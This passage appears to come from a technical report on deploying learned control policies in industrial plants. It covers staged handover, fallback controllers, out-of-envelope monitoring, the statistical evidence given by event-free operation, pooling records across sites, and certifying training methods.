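The first real test should give the policy little control. It might run one loop during the day shift and keep the valve within two points of where the old controller last held the tank steady. With a process gain of 2, this limits the temperature change to 4 °C, so an unstable loop would cause only a limited oscillation that engineers can see and stop. Later stages can widen the range and add loops, as the gas plant at Fadhili added sections of its unit.

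A narrow range can also hide problems. TR 5469 notes that simple output limits can make a system behave like the limiter. If a policy's output is at a limit most of the time, operators can't tell how the policy would behave with a wider range. Each stage should therefore last long enough to include the disturbances that matter, such as a change of feed, and should end only when the output has mostly stayed between the limits rather than at them.

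The plant also needs a fallback, usually the old controller. For changing systems, the switch has to happen while a safe state is still within reach, according to TR 5469. Suppose a reactor's temperature rises by 1 °C a minute until extra cooling takes effect. At the source plant the cooling takes 4 minutes to work, so switching to the fallback at 85 °C limits the peak to 89 °C, just below the 90 °C alarm. If the cooling takes 8 minutes at the target plant, the switching point copied from the source is too late, because the temperature reaches 93 °C.

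Engineers should test the fallback at every stage by triggering it, including by cutting the connection to the policy. A test in calm conditions can miss a failure that occurs when the old controller has to take over a process already far from its setpoint. A newly built plant has no old controller, so engineers have to tune a conventional one first. If the fallback is an operator, that person also needs practice, because CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

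Staged operation mostly misses rare events and slow damage. A spring trial doesn't include a heatwave, and corrosion may take years to show.

### Monitoring for conditions outside the envelope

After the handover, the plant needs a monitor that detects when conditions leave the envelope and starts the fallback. The monitor can compare the readings with the training data or check the policy's actions against limits. The policy's confidence is less reliable, since TR 5469 notes that networks can be confidently wrong. If the monitor uses AI too, its designers have to show how independent it is of the policy.

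Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. A monitor that checks every three minutes makes about 175,000 checks a year. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, operators get about 175 a year, or one every two days. If the plant leaves the envelope once a year, only one alarm in 176 is real, and operators may have stopped taking alarms seriously by then. Requiring several abnormal checks in a row would remove many false alarms, but each extra check delays the fallback by three minutes.

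Some changes leave the readings looking normal. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right response to the same inputs changes. Fouling can cause concept drift. The temperatures and flows stay in their usual ranges, but opening the cooling valve has half its former effect. Engineers can detect this by comparing the plant's response to each action with the response a model predicts. If the process hardly moves, as on a steady day, there is little response to compare. A monitor that uses the same faulty thermometer as the policy will also accept the thermometer's readings unless another instrument contradicts them.

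### What a period without events can prove

The owner may hope that a few quiet months will settle the matter. Suppose that dangerous excursions happen independently at a constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing none in a time T is

P(no events) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is

λ = 3/T.

| Operation without an event | 95% upper limit on the rate |
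|---|---|
| 3 months at one plant | 12 a year |
| 1 year at one plant | 3 a year |
| 34 plant-years | 1 in 11 years |
| 300 plant-years | 1 in 100 years |

Three months without an excursion therefore rule out very little. A policy that caused four excursions a year would still have a 37% chance of causing none in that time. The third row corresponds to the best failure rate that HSE lets an owner claim for an ordinary control system, and even that takes 34 plant-years to support with operating experience alone. If one event occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so supporting a rate of one event in 100 years takes about 470 plant-years.

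The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. Three months of winter operation provide little evidence about summer, and a major retraining produces a different policy, so the owner can't simply continue the earlier count.

Counting milder events gives an answer sooner. Suppose the temperature reached the alarm limit eight times a quarter on average under the old controller, and reaches it 20 times in the policy's first quarter. If the alarms are independent and the underlying rate has not changed, 20 or more would occur in only about one quarter in 4,000. The owner then has good reason to stop, although nothing dangerous has happened. A fall in alarms is weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because a new controller may cause fewer small excursions but more large ones.

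### Pooling experience from several sites

No single plant can collect 300 plant-years in a useful time, but 30 plants could do so in ten years. IEC 61511 offers a precedent for learning from earlier use, as its contents list includes requirements for selecting safety devices based on prior use (IEC, 2017). However, a pressure sensor does much the same job at each plant, whereas how well a controller works depends on the plant around it.

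Suppose that 100 plants run the same policy for a year, and that it causes no excursions at 99 of them and an average of one a year at the last. The chance that no plant has an excursion that year is 37%. If none does, the pooled record gives an upper limit of 3/100 excursions per plant per year, or one in 33 years. That limit is correct for the average plant, whose true rate is one in 100 years, but the hundredth plant's rate is 33 times the limit.

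An owner about to install the policy at another site needs to know how many different plants are in the record, as well as how many years. If the policy has proved suitable at n plants chosen at random, the 95% upper limit on the share of unsuitable plants is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 plants this is about 10%, and for three plants it is 63%, however long those three have run. Real plants are also not a random sample, because suppliers tend to start with the easy ones.

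Pooling records from different sites is reasonable when the sites run the same version of the policy, have similar equipment and hazards, count events the same way, and report every event, including those at installations that the owners switched off. With method transfer, each site has a different policy, so the pooled record is evidence only about the training procedure.

### Certifying the method or each installation

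A supplier that serves many plants would like an independent body to certify its method once. This would avoid repeated work and let a few specialists examine the training software more thoroughly than each owner could. If an error were found at one plant, the supplier could correct it at all of them. TR 5469 gives this approach some support. It describes two ways to gain confidence in a learned model, analysing the model itself or examining how its developers built and tested it, and says the first is generally harder.

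One argument against certifying a training method is that hazards are specific to each plant. The US rule requires the hazard analysis team to include at least one employee with experience of the specific process, and someone certifying the method would not have that experience. The same training procedure can also produce policies that behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. A flaw in a certified method could also reach every customer before anyone noticed it.

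Suppose a method produces suitable policies at all 60 plants in a certification study. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 5%. At that rate, a company that used the method at 40 new plants would expect two unsuitable policies, with an 87% chance of at least one. If tests at each site caught nine in ten of these, the expected number missed would be 0.2.

A certificate could therefore replace repeated examination of the training software, but not the work at the plant. It would be most useful if it listed the conditions under which it holds, such as the permitted range of process gain and dead time, the sensors required and the fastest disturbance tested. The owner would have to show that the target plant meets those conditions, test the policy with the plant's own control hardware, and hand over control in stages. A plant that did not meet the conditions, or no longer met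 them after a refit, would need a full assessment.
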